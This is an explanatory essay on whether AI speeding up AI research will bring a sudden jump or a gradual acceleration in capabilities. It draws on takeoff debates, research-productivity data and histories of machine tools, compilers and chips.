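# Whether AI-accelerated AI research will show up as a sudden jump or a gradual trend

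## What would count as a sudden jump, and what as a gradual trend?

AI research, the work of making AI systems more capable, runs in a cycle at companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Researchers have an idea, such as a change to how a model learns from its data, then write code for it and test it on small models. They put whatever works into a training run, in which thousands of chips adjust a large model over weeks or months. Then they evaluate the result and start again.

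For decades people did all of this themselves, helped only by ordinary software. AI systems have since taken over parts of it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives examples from the past ten years. In 2016 researchers used AI to find better procedures for training neural networks. In 2022 another group used it to design a more efficient method of matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in a training run. By 2026 AI systems were helping to write the code of new AI systems and running experiments to improve them.

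A better AI system speeds up AI research, which produces the next system sooner, and that system speeds up the research a little more. Ord calls this loop recursive self-improvement, and uses the term broadly enough to include loops in which people still do almost all the work and loops whose gains quickly fizzle out. In that sense, the loop is already running. It is still unclear whether AI capabilities will leap within weeks, settle into a faster but steady pace, or speed up so evenly that no one can name the month in which anything changed.

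*How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (Forethought, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip design, or chip production. *Software progress* means any gain that needs no extra chips, including gains from training algorithms, refinements after training, artificial training data, and ways of using more computing power while a model answers. The software loop is the fastest because training a new leading model takes about three months, by Forethought's estimate, whereas a new chip design needs many months to reach the factories and a new chip factory takes years to build.

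Better algorithms can substitute for more chips, so researchers often combine the two in one measure. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used *effective compute*, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company doubles its chips and halves the computation its algorithms need for a given result, its effective compute quadruples.

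### Where the question came from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and Good called what would follow an "intelligence explosion". Good didn't say how long this would take, and his loop starts only once a machine beats people at everything. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the speed in a long series of blog posts, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson reasoned from economic history, with the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as one of his test cases. He wrote that tools help to improve other tools all the time, but such bursts usually run out, and no more than three in human history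 had a large and lasting effect on the world's growth rate. Yudkowsky expected that an AI able to redesign itself would follow a curve "either flat (below a certain threshold) or FOOM", foom being slang for self-improvement at explosive speed. In his December 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*, he added that anything in between would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely. A reader objected in the comments that the growth constant in his equation can take any value, with no special line between slow and fast.

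The meanings of "slow" and "fast" have changed since. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, compares two definitions. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoff, meaning AI's rise from minor to overwhelming influence, by how long it lasts: decades or centuries is slow, months or years is moderate, and minutes to days is fast. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now grows just under 3 percent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, so a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would still mean growth more than six times as fast as today's. AI Impacts also looked for past cases in which output doubled within some period without first doubling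 over a period four times as long. It found them only between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, so even the Industrial Revolution was slow by this test.

### Four quantities that move at different speeds

Part of the disagreement was about what to measure. Yudkowsky was thinking of a machine's intelligence, and Christiano was thinking of the output of the whole economy. People who study AI companies today often mean a different quantity.

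The *researcher speed-up* is how many times faster researchers get their work done with AI than without it. If someone finishes in one day what used to take four, the speed-up is 4. Counts of output can mislead. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 it was merging about eight times as much code into its software as it used to, but Thomas Kwa, of the evaluation group METR, argued that this doesn't mean its researchers were working eight times faster. One commenter on Kwa's analysis gave the example of a team that now tries out more product ideas in code, because trying them has become easier, but finds good ones about as often as before.

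The *progress speed-up* is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than they did over an earlier period, whose dates must be stated for the number to mean anything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts to estimate it for one company. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the result was that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. A researcher speed-up need not produce an equal progress speed-up, since experiments and training runs take time however fast the staff work, and the gap could be very wide. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to the company's claims about its Mythos model, considers a reading of Anthropic's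 position in which overall progress would double only when a staff survey gave a speed-up of 40 times.

The *level of capability* is how good the best system is on a given date. Researchers track it with a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, or with the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. A high level doesn't imply fast progress, just as a car that has covered many miles may be moving slowly.

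*Economic output*, finally, is the value of everything an economy produces, and it can show little effect for years while the level of capability climbs. The LessWrong essay *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the AI part starts at a thousandth the size of the rest and doubles every year, while the rest grows 3 percent a year. Total growth is 3.1 percent in the first year and 4.4 percent in the fifth, which few people would notice, but 30 percent in the tenth. Anyone who watched only the total would report a sudden jump, although the AI part grew at a constant rate throughout.

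### Steps, bends and acceleration

Take the level of capability alone, then, and suppose that an index of it stands at 100 and normally rises 10 points a year.

A *step* is a one-off rise in the level, after which growth returns to its old rate. For example, the index gains 5 points at once, perhaps from a single good idea, then continues to grow by 10 points a year. A *bend* is a lasting change in the growth rate with no sudden rise in the level, as when the index starts climbing 20 points a year instead of 10. In *accelerating growth*, the rate keeps rising, as with yearly gains of 10, 12, 15, 20 and 30 points.

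| Time from now | Old trend | Step | Bend | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 105 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 months | 105 | 110 | 110 | 105 |
| 1 year | 110 | 115 | 120 | 110 |
| 2 years | 120 | 125 | 140 | 122 |
| 3 years | 130 | 135 | 160 | 137 |
| 5 years | 150 | 155 | 200 | 187 |

After six months, the step and the bend give the same reading. The step has added 5 points at once and 5 more through ordinary growth, while the bend has added 10 points by growing at 20 a year. Both put the index at 110, where the old trend would have reached 105, so in both cases it has risen twice as fast as usual. After a year, the index stands at 115 with the step and 120 with the bend, which is enough to tell them apart provided that the index is accurate to within a few points.

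The accelerating curve is harder to detect because it matches the old trend for the first year and is only 2 points ahead after two years, a smaller lead than the step produces. By the fifth year it gains more than the bend does. The clearest sign of acceleration is that the time needed to gain 10 points, at each year's pace, falls from 12 months in the first year to 10, 8, 6 and then 4.

Actual data can mix these shapes. The research group Epoch AI compared several curves on four measures of AI capability. On three of them, it found strong evidence that progress had sped up relative to a single straight trend from 2023 onward. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports that the best description was two separate lines, one for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought both a one-off jump (a step) and a trend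 two to three times as steep (a bend). But several other upward-curving fits did well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, put observers in the situation described in the six-month row. A single high score could reflect either a lasting acceleration or a temporary boost from extra compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's scores, raises the possibility that Anthropic had put an unusual amount of computing power into it. If so, later models may improve more slowly as compute returns to trend, though perhaps still faster than the old rate.

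### Smooth curves can be fast

*Steady exponential growth* adds the same percentage in every period, so the absolute gains get bigger even though the process hasn't changed. Something that doubles every year goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. On a chart with a linear scale, the line seems to take off near the right-hand edge, whichever year the chart ends.

A logarithmic scale removes the illusion by spacing the axis in multiples, so the distance from 1 to 2 is the same as the distance from 8 to 16. Exponential growth at a constant rate then appears as a straight line, because each doubling adds the same height and takes the same time. (In symbols, if A = A₀eᵏᵗ, then ln A = ln A₀ + kt, a line with slope k.) A step raises the line but leaves its slope unchanged. A bend makes the line steeper from some date on. Accelerating growth keeps curving upwards, because each doubling takes less time than the one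 before.

Whether progress appears to have sped up can depend on the axis scale. Epoch AI fits a line to the logarithm of the time horizon, so a horizon that doubles at regular intervals doesn't count as acceleration, even though each doubling adds more hours than the last.

Even growth that looks steady on a logarithmic chart can be accelerating. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, plots the combined revenue of leading AI companies on such a chart, and the line looks straight. But revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. No single company had to grow faster for this to happen. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of revenue rose. For Todd, the crucial question is whether that continues once Anthropic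 makes up most of the total.

A continuous curve has no breaks, but it can still rise quickly. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every three months. Someone who checks it weekly sees a small rise of about 5 percent each time, while someone who checks it yearly sees it multiply by 16. Over a decade, it would grow about a trillionfold. Even when progress inside a company is smooth, the public sees it as a series of steps, because companies release new models every few months.

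Steady growth can also look like a sudden jump when it crosses a threshold people care about. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year but which outsiders can measure only vaguely. Someone publishes a minor paper about a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but society changes completely in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The growth rate is the same in both years, and people work that out only afterwards, once they know what to measure.

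Forethought treats suddenness and size as separate questions. The handover from human-driven to AI-driven progress could take anywhere from months to decades, and the pace of progress could rise 2-fold or 100-fold over that period. Davidson's 2023 model has no built-in jump, but his median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them.

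## Why do some researchers expect the change to be smooth?

Some researchers expect a smooth change for three reasons. Weak versions of a technology usually arrive before strong ones. Companies automate research a few tasks at a time, and each cycle of using AI to build better AI takes months. Researchers have also been getting better tools for decades, so the past trend already includes the effect of better tools on research. Smooth progress could still be fast, and people who accept all three reasons disagree about how fast it will be.

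### Weaker versions come first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that it is usually easier to work out how to do something slightly badly than how to do it well. If many people want the thing, and the worse version is almost as useful, somebody will build the worse version first. An AI that could double the world's output in four years should therefore come before one that could double it in one year. Christiano bases his definition of a slow takeoff on this sequence.

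The same reasoning applies to AI that does AI research. Systems that speed up the field a little should come first, then systems that speed it up considerably, and then systems that speed it up enormously. Christiano concludes that this feedback loop will accelerate progress without a sudden jump in either AI capabilities or their rate of improvement.

The case for a smooth change depends on competition. When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the question online in September 2021, one of their test cases was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Yudkowsky thought it broke the trend in computer Go. Christiano guessed that most of the break would disappear after adjusting for spending, since the field had gone from lone programmers to a large team, though he admitted that he didn't know the history in detail. It is easier to improve things that people have spent little on. Christiano expected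 the industry to be spending trillions of dollars by the time AI can do AI research, which would leave few large, cheap improvements for one team to find.

Christiano thought smooth progress could still be very fast. He imagined an AI that makes the whole field twice as productive, then another doubling perhaps six months later, and another three months after that. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into a single year. Some limit would intervene first, but until then growth would accelerate without a sudden jump. He did think an abrupt takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or couldn't, and then one day started. Scott Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano put the overall chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

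Yudkowsky agreed that precursors always exist but argued that they don't matter much, because an earlier system can contain 95 percent of the technology and have less than 10 percent of the effect. He pointed out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

His other example was a nuclear pile, an early form of reactor. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and the multiplication factor is the average number of these that go on to split another atom. Yudkowsky noted that factors of 0.999 and 1.001 give hugely different results. A tiny change in design can therefore decide whether the reaction dies out or grows explosively. If each pile starts with 1,000 neutrons, after 1,000 generations the first has 368 left and the second has about 2,700. After 10,000 generations, the first has none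 and the second has 22 million.

The two piles behave almost identically at first and take thousands of generations to diverge. A neutron generation lasts a fraction of a second, but if a generation of AI takes three months, 1,000 of them take 250 years, so a research loop just above the threshold would long look almost the same as one just below it. An abrupt rise requires a factor well above 1 or very short generations. Alexander doubts that the comparison fits at all, because AI research has no equivalent of lost neutrons, and any AI that can keep improving itself is "critical" in some sense.

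A harder objection is that smooth progress on a benchmark may not mean smooth progress in what AI can do. Language models have improved fairly steadily at predicting the text of the Penn Treebank, a standard test collection, and GPT-3 mostly continued that trend. When a reader pointed this out, the writer Gwern replied that you can't tell from a score what a model can do, and that one score might belong to a toy and the next to a useful product. Christiano responded by asking for a better measure. If Yudkowsky cared about the jobs that AI does or the money people pay for it, Christiano would predict gradual change in those too. Researchers can also try to measure the speed of AI research, so the objection is weaker here than it would be for, say, the first AI able to design a new weapon.

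Christiano's forecast for coding tools has held up well. In 2021 he expected "crappy coding assistants", then slightly less crappy ones, which would speed up coding a great deal before anything dramatic happened. He considered Codex, OpenAI's coding model of that year, close to useless. The tools had gradually become useful by the time Anthropic's merged code rose eightfold. This is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it seems, since he also expected useful but limited systems before a sudden jump.

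### Chimpanzees and humans

Yudkowsky's main precedent for a sudden change is human evolution. Chimpanzees have nearly all the brain machinery that people have but far less than a tenth of their effect on the world. According to Alexander, the change from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and the change from chimpanzee to human each involved a roughly fourfold increase in neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. That second change took about seven million of the some 500 million years since the Cambrian period. The same fraction of AI's history, which Alexander dates from a 1955 conference, is about a year.

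Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for technological ability. Chimpanzees survive and reproduce in other ways, so a simple change that would have made them far better at designing tools or building up culture could go unused for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally adds one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, but only because the company had neglected something obvious. AI developers want useful systems and will make any simple change that improves them, so missed gains like these shouldn't accumulate.

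Yudkowsky conceded that progress towards general ability should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for it, but he thought evolution had still revealed something about which designs are possible. Fairly few genetic changes separate chimpanzees from people, and the human brain, which evolution selected for chipping hand axes and outwitting rivals, proved general enough to build a nuclear plant. If AI has an equivalent to those changes, its inventors may not come across weaker versions first.

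Christiano's answer explains why evolution left a large gain unexploited. It doesn't guarantee that AI developers have left none, because they can only make changes they have thought of. Still, a single case from such different conditions is weak evidence for a sudden jump. Richard Ngo criticised Christiano's answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), but his critique moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. He added that settling the question would make little practical difference, because Christiano's continuous takeoff is already much faster than any mainstream view predicts.

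In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects the comparison between human evolution and AI training altogether. The comparison holds that evolution slowly produced human learning, which was much faster and soon outran it, and that AI training will do the same. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summarised the reasoning in an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In Patel's account, people had modern brains some 60,000 years ago but began farming only 10,000 years ago. In between, they had to build a culture that could store knowledge and pass it on. AI systems have that advantage from the start, because developers train each new model on the same written record and often on the output of earlier models.

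His guest, Andrej Karpathy, only partly agreed. Karpathy worked at OpenAI in its early days and later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars. He said that language models don't yet write books for one another or build up a store of their own knowledge, and that this lack of culture is one of the things limiting them. He firmly expects gradual change, but his remark is consistent with a one-off gain like the one humans had.

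### Automation in parts, with delays

The second premise is that companies would hand research over to AI gradually. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and its companion note on suddenness give two reasons to expect this.

One reason is the delay between a piece of research and the better AI that results from it, which is about three months for software and longer for chips. This limits how often AI can improve, but not how much it improves each time. With four generations a year, gains of 10 percent per generation compound to 46 percent, while gains of 50 percent compound to a fivefold rise. Some software improvements also arrive sooner than three months, because refining an existing model takes much less time than training a new one.

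The other reason is that research consists of many tasks, and AI learns them at different times. Forethought expects automation to be more gradual where the tasks are varied, where data on how people do them don't yet exist, and where each attempt takes a long time. Software research fits this description least, because its tasks are fairly similar, they take place entirely on computers, and the companies that want to automate them employ the experts. Chip design also happens on computers, but much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at other companies, and engineers have to run experiments in the physical world. Chip production also requires mining, transport, construction and factory work.

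| Loop | Main source of delay | How much faster progress might become at first |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about 3 months | 2 to 20 times |
| Chip technology | Refitting factories and making a stock of new chips: many months | 2 to 4 times with an AI chip designer that thinks 100 times as fast as people; 4 to 14 times with a perfect processor design |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | Probably the smallest gain; no figure |

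Forethought calls the software figures very speculative. They are based on the idea that the few hundred people working on software research at leading companies in early 2025 could quickly become the equivalent of millions once AI can do their jobs. The time needed for experiments and training runs would limit the gain.

How smooth the change looks depends on how long the handover to AI lasts. If progress becomes 10 times faster over ten years, at an even rate, its pace rises about 26 percent each year. If the same speed-up takes one year, the pace rises about 21 percent each month. Both curves are continuous, but anyone who checked once a year would see the second as a jump.

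Forethought thinks the transition could be abrupt even if the premise holds. If the software loop produced a large and rapid rise in capability, the resulting AI could suddenly automate chip work and shorten the delays there too. Forethought considers both a gradual and a bumpy scenario plausible. In the gradual one, progress accelerates only after AI and robots have taken over all three loops. In the bumpy one, software improves rapidly until effective compute has grown about a thousandfold, then progress slows before the chip loops take over.

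Christiano argued that by the time people finally drop out of research, they will be contributing little, so their departure can't speed it up much. Yudkowsky replied that this poorly describes how cars replaced horses, or how machines overtook people at Go. Alexander agrees with Christiano that partial automation is possible. He suspects that in some laboratories interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for certain problems, so there must be levels of ability at which an AI could do two thirds of AI research but not the rest.

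In *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, the engineer Eric Drexler expects AI to speed up research through thousands of tools that each make the work a little easier. He compares them to software that computes gradients, the quantities that show how to adjust a neural network. Researchers once had to derive gradients by hand for each family of models, until Theano and later programs automated the mathematics and opened the field to far more people. Drexler therefore sees "a gradual accumulation of capabilities, not sudden systemic leaps". But he adds that although relaxing one bottleneck changes little, removing all of them would mean a revolution.

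### The tools are already in the trend

Karpathy takes this view of tools further than Drexler does. He told Patel that he has a hard time saying where AI begins. Programmers already get help from code editors, type checkers (which catch certain mistakes before a program runs) and search engines, whose ranking of results is arguably AI. Compilers, which translate programs into instructions for the machine, took over work that people once did by hand. Karpathy sees Google Search, autocomplete and Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) as "part of the same speed-up of the whole thing". He therefore regards the recursive self-improvement that AI companies talk about as business as usual.

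Karpathy's experience at the time also supported his view. He had just released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for building a small version of ChatGPT, and had relied on autocomplete because coding agents kept misunderstanding his unusual design. Agents have improved a great deal since October 2025, so this evidence is now weaker, but his argument about trends doesn't depend on it.

Suppose new tools have made research 5 percent faster every year for decades. The first column below continues that trend from a research speed of 100. In the second, the yearly gain rises to 10 percent and stays there. In the third, it starts at 5 percent and rises by 5 percentage points a year.

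| Year | Gain stays at 5% | Gain rises to 10% | Gain keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 | 110 | 105 |
| 2 | 110 | 121 | 116 |
| 3 | 116 | 133 | 133 |
| 4 | 122 | 146 | 159 |
| 5 | 128 | 161 | 199 |

An extrapolation of the old trend already includes another 5 percent gain from next year's tools. Adding more because AI now helps build AI would count that gain twice. Research speed bends upwards only if the yearly gain increases, as in the second column, and it accelerates only if the gain keeps increasing, as in the third.

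Research can get faster every year while AI capabilities follow a straight line, if improvements also become harder to find. Alexander mentions research suggesting that science typically needs an exponentially growing number of researchers to keep up a constant rate of discovery. Suppose a capability index is rising by 10 points a year, and each point takes 5 percent more work than it did the year before. If AI tools speed up research by 5 percent a year, the index will keep rising by 10 points a year, and the tools' contribution won't be visible in the trend. If the tools stopped improving, the yearly gain would fall to 9.5 points, then 9.1, and so on.

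Karpathy's premise that tools have always helped to build better tools shows that recursion alone is no reason to expect a sudden jump. But the premise gives no reason to think that the yearly gain will stay the same.

The gain could grow without any unusual event. Suppose AI adds 1 percent to what researchers achieve without it, and this contribution doubles every year. Research speed, relative to a world without AI, goes from 1.01 to 1.02, 1.04, 1.08, 1.16, 1.32 and 1.64. It rises by 1 percent in the first year, 7 percent in the fourth and 24 percent in the sixth. A trend fitted to the first three years does include AI's contribution, as Karpathy says, but that contribution was so small that the trend hardly helps predict the sixth year. Christiano similarly expected total output to change slope fairly quickly around the time AI's output catches up with people's, because AI's output is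 growing faster.

Mowshowitz raises a related complaint in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He writes that all of computing can be described as one long process of self-improvement, but that it isn't obvious which forecast this description favours. He also finds Karpathy inconsistent. Karpathy accepted that an intelligence explosion has been under way for decades and agreed with Patel that it continues a "hyper-exponential" trend, one whose growth rate rises. Minutes later, he predicted that economic growth would stay at about 2 percent a year. Karpathy may have been thinking of how steady 2 percent growth gets steeper on an ordinary chart, but its growth rate doesn't rise.

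### A tool or a worker?

Patel objected that the comparison with earlier tools fails once AI can replace a person outright. He was talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a full substitute for a human worker that runs on a server, rather than about the coding assistants of 2025. He called such a system "labor itself", and labour is what companies are short of. He compared its arrival to adding ten billion people to the planet, and pointed out that Hong Kong and Shenzhen grew by more than 10 percent a year for decades when they had plenty of people and relatively little capital.

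One reason to expect the yearly gain to rise is that AI could go from helping researchers to doing their whole job. A tool increases what each researcher gets done, but the number of researchers grows only as fast as companies can hire. An AI that does the whole job also increases the number of researchers, and its owners can run as many copies as their chips allow.

Karpathy replied that computers were already a form of labour. They took over information processing that people used to do for a living, and many jobs disappeared, but growth continued as before. Self-driving cars are now taking over driving in the same way. He said he was willing to be convinced either way.

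The weakness in this reply is that earlier computers took over only some tasks, so human work remained a bottleneck, while Patel predicts a machine that can do all of them. Karpathy doubts that such a machine will arrive all at once. In call centres, for instance, he expects AI to handle about 80 percent of the volume at first and pass the rest to people, who would also supervise it. If research goes the same way, the number of people available for the remaining tasks will continue to limit its pace, and Karpathy's analogy with earlier tools will hold for longer.

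Karpathy also accused Patel of assuming a "discrete jump" with no historical precedent. Patel offered the Industrial Revolution, when growth went from roughly 0.2 percent a year to 2 percent. He didn't claim that any single invention was responsible, and said that someone who zoomed in on 1770 or 1870 wouldn't find one. Patel was describing an increase in the growth rate, while Karpathy was arguing against a sudden jump in output, so for part of the conversation they weren't contradicting each other. As for whether the growth rate did increase that much, Karpathy said that he was a little suspicious of the records from before the Industrial Revolution and would have to take a look.

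## What happened when earlier tools were used to build their successors?

Karpathy treats AI as the latest in a long line of tools. Machine tools, compilers and computer chips are the best comparison, because engineers used each directly to build its own successors. None of the three led to runaway improvement, but the reasons differ.

### Machine tools

Machine tools, such as lathes, cut or shape metal. They are themselves made of metal parts, so an accurate machine tool can help make an even more accurate one. Roe (1916), in *English and American Tool Builders*, traces how this happened in Britain and America.

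James Watt thought of the separate condenser, the idea behind his steam engine, in the spring of 1765. He recalled that within a day or two he had the complete engine in his mind. He then spent ten years trying to build it at full size. A piston has to fit its cylinder closely or steam leaks past it, but nobody could bore a large cylinder accurately. One of Watt's 18-inch cylinders was three eighths of an inch wider in one direction than in the other. He stuffed the gaps with cork, oiled rags and old hats.

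An earlier boring machine held its cutter on the end of a long, thin bar, so the cutter followed any crookedness in the casting. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson made the bar heavier, ran it through the cylinder and supported it at the far end. The cutter now slid along a straight bar, so the hole came out straight even when the casting was crooked. Two years later Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, reported that Wilkinson had bored a 50-inch cylinder with an error smaller than the thickness of an old shilling. Roe credits this machine with making the steam engine a commercial success. Wilkinson then ordered the first engine that Boulton and Watt built at their Soho works, to blow the bellows of his ironworks. The engine helped him make more iron, but it didn't make his next boring machine more accurate.

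Henry Maudslay's screw-cutting lathe contributed more directly to its own improvement. In such a lathe, a long screw called the lead screw moves the cutting tool along the turning workpiece, so the tool cuts a spiral groove. Any unevenness in the lead screw tends to reappear in the new screw, so Maudslay needed good screws before he could build a good lathe. He made them by pressing a hardened knife, set at a precise angle, against a turning cylinder of wood or soft metal. The angled blade made the cylinder creep forward while a second tool cut the thread. He made hundreds of screws this way, and a few years before 1800 he used the best of them to build his first screw-cutting lathe.

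At first Maudslay had to fit a different lead screw for each thread spacing. By about 1800 he had a lathe with one lead screw, of 30 threads to the inch, and 28 interchangeable gear wheels. If a 15-tooth wheel on the workpiece drove a 50-tooth wheel on the lead screw, each turn of the workpiece gave the lead screw 0.3 of a turn and moved the tool a hundredth of an inch. The new screw then had 100 threads to the inch, more than three times as fine as the screw that guided the tool. Maudslay used lathes of this design to cut the best screws anyone had yet made. Instrument makers used one of these screws to mark out scales for astronomy.

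Part of the accuracy came from clever procedures and manual skill. Maudslay, for example, made flat metal plates three at a time and corrected each against the others. Two plates can fit each other while one bulges and the other is hollow, but if three plates all fit one another, all three must be flat. A patient worker can use this method to make a surface flatter than any already in the workshop.

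The equipment of 1775 had hardly changed for generations. By 1850, according to Roe, it was essentially the same as in the early twentieth century, and most of the change had come between about 1800 and 1840. Progress therefore sped up a great deal for about forty years, then slowed to refinements of the same basic machines.

Roe attributes the speed to new demand for accurate tools from textile mills, steam engines and railways, and to experience passing from one mechanic to the next. Maudslay spent eight years in the workshop of the lockmaker Joseph Bramah. Joseph Clement worked for Bramah and then for Maudslay, and Joseph Whitworth worked for both Maudslay and Clement. Their work on screw threads shows how the gains built up. Maudslay settled on standard threads for his own workshop, Clement began to manufacture standard thread-cutting tools, and Whitworth standardised threads for all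 of England. A lathe can cut a new lead screw in far less time than these steps took. The time between generations of tools depended on how long people took to learn a trade, set up a business and persuade others to copy them.

Even excellent machines could spread slowly. Between 1800 and 1808 Maudslay built 44 machines, designed mainly by Marc Brunel, to make wooden pulley blocks for the Royal Navy at Portsmouth. With them, ten unskilled men could do the work of 110 skilled ones. Yet the machines ran for two generations with little influence on the rest of British manufacturing. In 1855 Britain imported gun-making machinery from America, along with a system of interchangeable parts that Portsmouth had been using for almost fifty years. One wooden lathe from 1800, of a centuries-old type, was still in use in 1879.

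### Compilers

An optimising compiler translates a program into machine instructions and tries to make it run faster, for instance by removing repeated calculations. Compilers are programs too, so an optimising compiler can translate itself and make itself faster.

Suppose that programmers have an old compiler and write the source code for a new one, which contains better rules for producing fast programs.

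1. The old compiler translates the new source code into a working program, copy 1. Copy 1 follows the new rules, so it produces fast programs. But the old compiler chose the instructions inside copy 1, so copy 1 itself runs slowly.
2. Copy 1 translates the same source code and produces copy 2. Copy 2 follows the new rules as well, and its own instructions are now the fast kind.
3. Copy 2 translates the source code once more and produces copy 3, which is identical to copy 2.

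The gain stops there because copies 1 and 2 follow the same rules. They produce the same instructions from the same source code, and copy 2 only produces them sooner. If the new rules make programs run 50 percent faster and copy 1 takes 60 seconds to translate the source code, copy 2 and every later copy take 40 seconds. The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, use this as a test. They build it three times in a row, and if the second and third copies differ, they know something has gone wrong.

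Compilers improve further only when somebody writes better optimisation rules, and this has gone slowly. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting proposed a rough way to measure the progress by comparing a program's speed with the compiler's optimisations switched on and off. He guessed that after some 36 years of research, optimisations made programs about four times as fast, which is one doubling every 18 years.

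In *On Proebsting's Law*, Scott (2001) ran the experiment on 17 standard test programs. Compiler optimisation made everyday programs 3.3 times as fast on average and scientific ones 8.1 times as fast. Over the 45 years since research began, these gains average about 2.8 and 4.9 percent a year, whereas hardware sped up by 60 percent a year. The comparison slightly understates what compilers had achieved, because Scott's compiler still made some improvements with the optimisations switched off.

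A later informal test, zeux (2022), *On Proebsting's Law*, found even smaller gains. It compared two versions of the LLVM compiler released about ten years apart. The newer one mostly produced code that ran 10 to 20 percent faster, but took more than twice as long to compile it. zeux joked that, at that rate, the law should allow 50 years for a doubling. The test used a single library that its programmer had already tuned by hand, which may have left little for any compiler to improve. Still, it shows how improving a tool can slow work on its successor. A faster compiler would save programmers time, some of which they could spend improving compilers, but here the extra optimisation made them wait longer.

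Compilers also let people write in languages far more convenient than machine instructions. By making programmers more productive, they may have helped considerably in building their successors, but code speed doesn't measure that benefit. Proebsting himself wondered whether programmers' productivity would be a better target for research. Computational Complexity's *moores law of code optimization* (2015) adds that chip designers have built some compiler optimisations into hardware, where they count as hardware progress.

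### Computer chips

Engineers design chips with software that runs on the previous generation of chips. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a 2010 essay by the writer and software engineer Ramez Naam that describes this process at Intel. Faster chips let the company run more sophisticated simulations, and its design software can take over more of the work from the hundreds of people on each project. The extra computing power lets engineers test designs they couldn't test before, so each round brings something new, unlike recompiling the same source code.

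If that had been the only change, each generation of chips should have arrived sooner than the last. Instead, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for more than four decades, a regularity known as Moore's law. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) put this growth at 35 percent a year, compounded continuously, which is 41 percent from one year to the next. They then looked at how much research that growth had taken.

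"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates how many researchers the chip industry's research spending could have hired, by dividing the total spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment by the average pay of highly educated workers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Research productivity, defined as the growth rate of chip density divided by the number of researchers, fell by about 6.8 percent a year, to an eighteenth of its starting value. Had it stayed constant, chip density would have been growing 18 times as fast by 2014.

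The size of the increase depends on what counts as research on chips. When Bloom and colleagues included only the share of each company's research that matched its share of semiconductor patents, they got an 8-fold rise, and their broadest measure gave 26-fold. Intel's research effort rose 347-fold, but Intel was a very young company in 1971, with 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending. Researchers may also duplicate each other's work, so 18 times as many people may not have 18 times as many different ideas. As a check, Bloom and colleagues assume that the flow of ideas grows only with the three-quarters power of the number of researchers, which makes the effective increase about 9-fold. Productivity fell substantially under all of these assumptions.

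These figures already include whatever help researchers got from better chips and software. Suppose the tools made each researcher eight times as productive over the period. With 18 times as many researchers, each doubling of chip density would then have become 144 times as hard. The spending data are consistent with both strong feedback from better tools on a very hard problem and weak feedback on an easier one. In either case, better tools alone weren't enough to keep chip density doubling at the same pace.

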